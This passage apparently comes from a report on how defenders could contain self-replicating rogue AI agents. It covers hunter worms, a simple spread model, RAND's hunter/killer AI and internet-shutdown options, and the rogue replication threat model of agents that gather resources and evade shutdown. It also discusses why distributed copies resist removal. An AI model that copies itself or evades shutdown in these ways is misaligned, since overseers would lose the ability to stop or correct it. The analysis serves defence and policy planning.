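Hajime, a worm that researchers found in October 2016, infected many of the same devices as Mirai. It blocked some of the routes that Mirai used and displayed a message saying that its author was securing systems. Researchers found no attack function in it. But it was stored only in memory, so restarting a device removed Hajime and its protection and left the default password in place. Its author could also have sent it new functions at any time, and the devices' owners had only the message as evidence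 of the author's intentions.

A hunter that spreads by itself also needs a quick start. Let i be the share of suitable hosts that an agent holds and h the share that the hunter holds. Suppose that both spread at rate K and that the hunter can take hosts from the agent but not the other way round. Then

di/dt = K i (1 − i − 2h)

dh/dt = K h (1 − h)

The agent shrinks once i + 2h is above 1. The second equation doesn't contain i, so the hunter eventually takes every host, however many the agent holds. But if the hunter starts from one copy, 10 doubling times after the agent did, the agent holds most of the hosts for about 10 doubling times. Starting the hunter on 1,000 machines at once would remove that delay.

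The equations assume that the hunter can get in wherever the agent did. If the agent patched the hole it came through or changed the passwords, the hunter would need new attacks to get in.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers two AI versions of this idea. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that a rogue AI needs. They would have to modify themselves to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures. Ideally they would also have a kill switch, though the rogue AI might find and use it. "Hunter/killer AI" would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

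Vermeer worries most that people may not be able to make the hunter both effective and controllable. Restrictions that keep it under control could leave it too weak to beat an unrestricted opponent. But defenders could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on stolen machines. Kimwolf's two million household devices are estimated to provide about as much computing power as 40 H100 GPUs, and a government or large company could easily give a hunter ten times that.

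More computing power helps a hunter find copies and plan, but it doesn't give the hunter the right to enter other people's machines. The safest hunter is one that owners install themselves, because it doesn't have to break in or copy itself, which were Welchia's main faults. Like ordinary security software, it misses machines whose owners don't install it, and copies last longest on those neglected machines.

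### Whether anyone could shut down a widespread agent

The research organisation METR described a "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. Air and colleagues summarise it as treating agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. They add that an agent that spreads by itself can't be contained at a single point, so defenders have to disable every copy. Futurism quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, as saying the world is "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

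There may be no single off switch, as Air and colleagues say, but defenders don't have to reach every copy at once. If they hold R below 1 for long enough, the remaining copies die out through ordinary removal, as SIS outbreaks do. A few thousand computers is also a small number compared with the millions in Kimwolf. The owners of a few thousand GPU servers could switch them off in a day if they knew which ones were running copies.

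Copies of large models are easier for defenders to find. Nolan explains that the largest models have to run in data centres, where developers can monitor them and shut them down. Watkins, whom Live Science quotes on the difficulty of copying Mythos, thinks attackers are more likely in the near term to use AI agents to speed up existing crime than to let a leading model spread across the internet. These arguments apply much less to small open-weight models.

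Household devices are the hardest case. Zhou and Freeman point out that an agent spread over them has no central point to shut off, and 量子位 writes that unplugging one box would not affect the network as a whole. This is true when the agent runs as more than 100,000 separate groups of 15 boxes, but each group stops working when it loses a box, until it finds a replacement. Disconnecting a random 5% of all boxes would interrupt 54% of the groups, and disconnecting 10% would interrupt 79%. Cleaning a small share of devices every day could therefore hurt such an agent much more than it would hurt a normal botnet, in which each device works alone.

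### Electromagnetic pulses and internet shutdowns

Vermeer asks what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that threatened the survival of humanity or the government. The AI he imagines can function without human maintenance, which is far beyond anything the Palisade or Toronto agents did. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, although he considers them preferable when defenders know the targets.

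His most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The resulting electromagnetic pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre conductor and destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and data centres may be similarly shielded. Each explosion would also produce strong fields over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

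To justify this, leaders would have to believe that the pulses would damage the AI more than they damaged people's ability to fight it. They would also have to convince other nuclear powers that the launches weren't an attack. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions would hold.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, and Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

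| Method | What it needs | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that direct traffic between large networks | Control of nearly all the main backbone providers, many of them outside the US | The AI could set up routes through smaller networks |
| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system | Control of 12 operators, nine of them in the US | Stored records keep names working for about a day, and the AI could use numerical addresses |
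| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Action at hundreds of sites in many countries | Private links, satellites and connections within countries remain |

He considers the root servers the most practical target, since the other three operators are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But losing the root servers would affect an agent less than most programs, because it can work from lists of numerical addresses. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. That would be a bigger obstacle for an agent that has to send 54 gigabytes than for one that passes on a short prompt.

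None of these methods removes a copy. A complete shutdown would stop the spread between networks, but copies would still run and could still spread inside each one. Even if none of 10,000 copies could reproduce, and half disappeared every 10 days, it would take 133 days for the number to fall to one. If half disappeared every day, it would take 13 days. Defenders would also be unable to use the internet to send warnings, patches and removal tools. This might slow removal, and the length of the shutdown would depend on how quickly copies were removed.

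Vermeer suggests combining the options by using hunter/killer AI first and then shutting down the internet to limit further spread. A shutdown would also stop the hunter/killer AI from reaching new machines, so it would need to be in place already or have communication links that the rogue AI couldn't use.

He concludes that the existing technical tools may not offer an effective solution. He rates AI hunters as more promising than the others but highly speculative, and puts more weight on prevention and on agreements made before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from another RAND project, describes an exercise, run four times, in which a simulated National Security Council had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread widely, and wanted a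 plan ready beforehand.
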